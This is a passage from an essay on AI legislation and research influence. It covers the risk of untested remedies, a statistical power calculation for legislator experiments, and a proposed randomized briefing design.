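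Using more research doesn't always improve policy. Cities adopted changes that hadn't worked almost as often as changes that had. A persuasive researcher with good ties to a senator's office could win support for an audit rule that achieves nothing. This danger is greater in AI than in tax collection because there are fewer trials that could expose the mistake. Researchers who brief legislators on an untested remedy should therefore say that it is untested and suggest how the law could produce evidence of whether it works. SB 53 does a little of this by requiring public summaries of incident reports every year, starting in January 2027.

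An experiment on AI legislation would be more informative than any of these comparisons, but a single state has too few legislators for the simplest design. Suppose 10% of legislators would cosponsor an AI bill without a briefing and 16% would with one. Researchers would need about 490 legislators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and New Jersey has only 120 in total.

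Zelizer's method could avoid this problem. A team could prepare neutral briefings on a dozen AI bills in each of several states and randomly choose which ones each legislator receives. Legislative staff could give half of the briefings and outside researchers the other half, to test whether the messenger matters for AI too. The team should record amendments as well as cosponsorship, because a useful briefing might reduce support for a bill by exposing a badly drafted clause.
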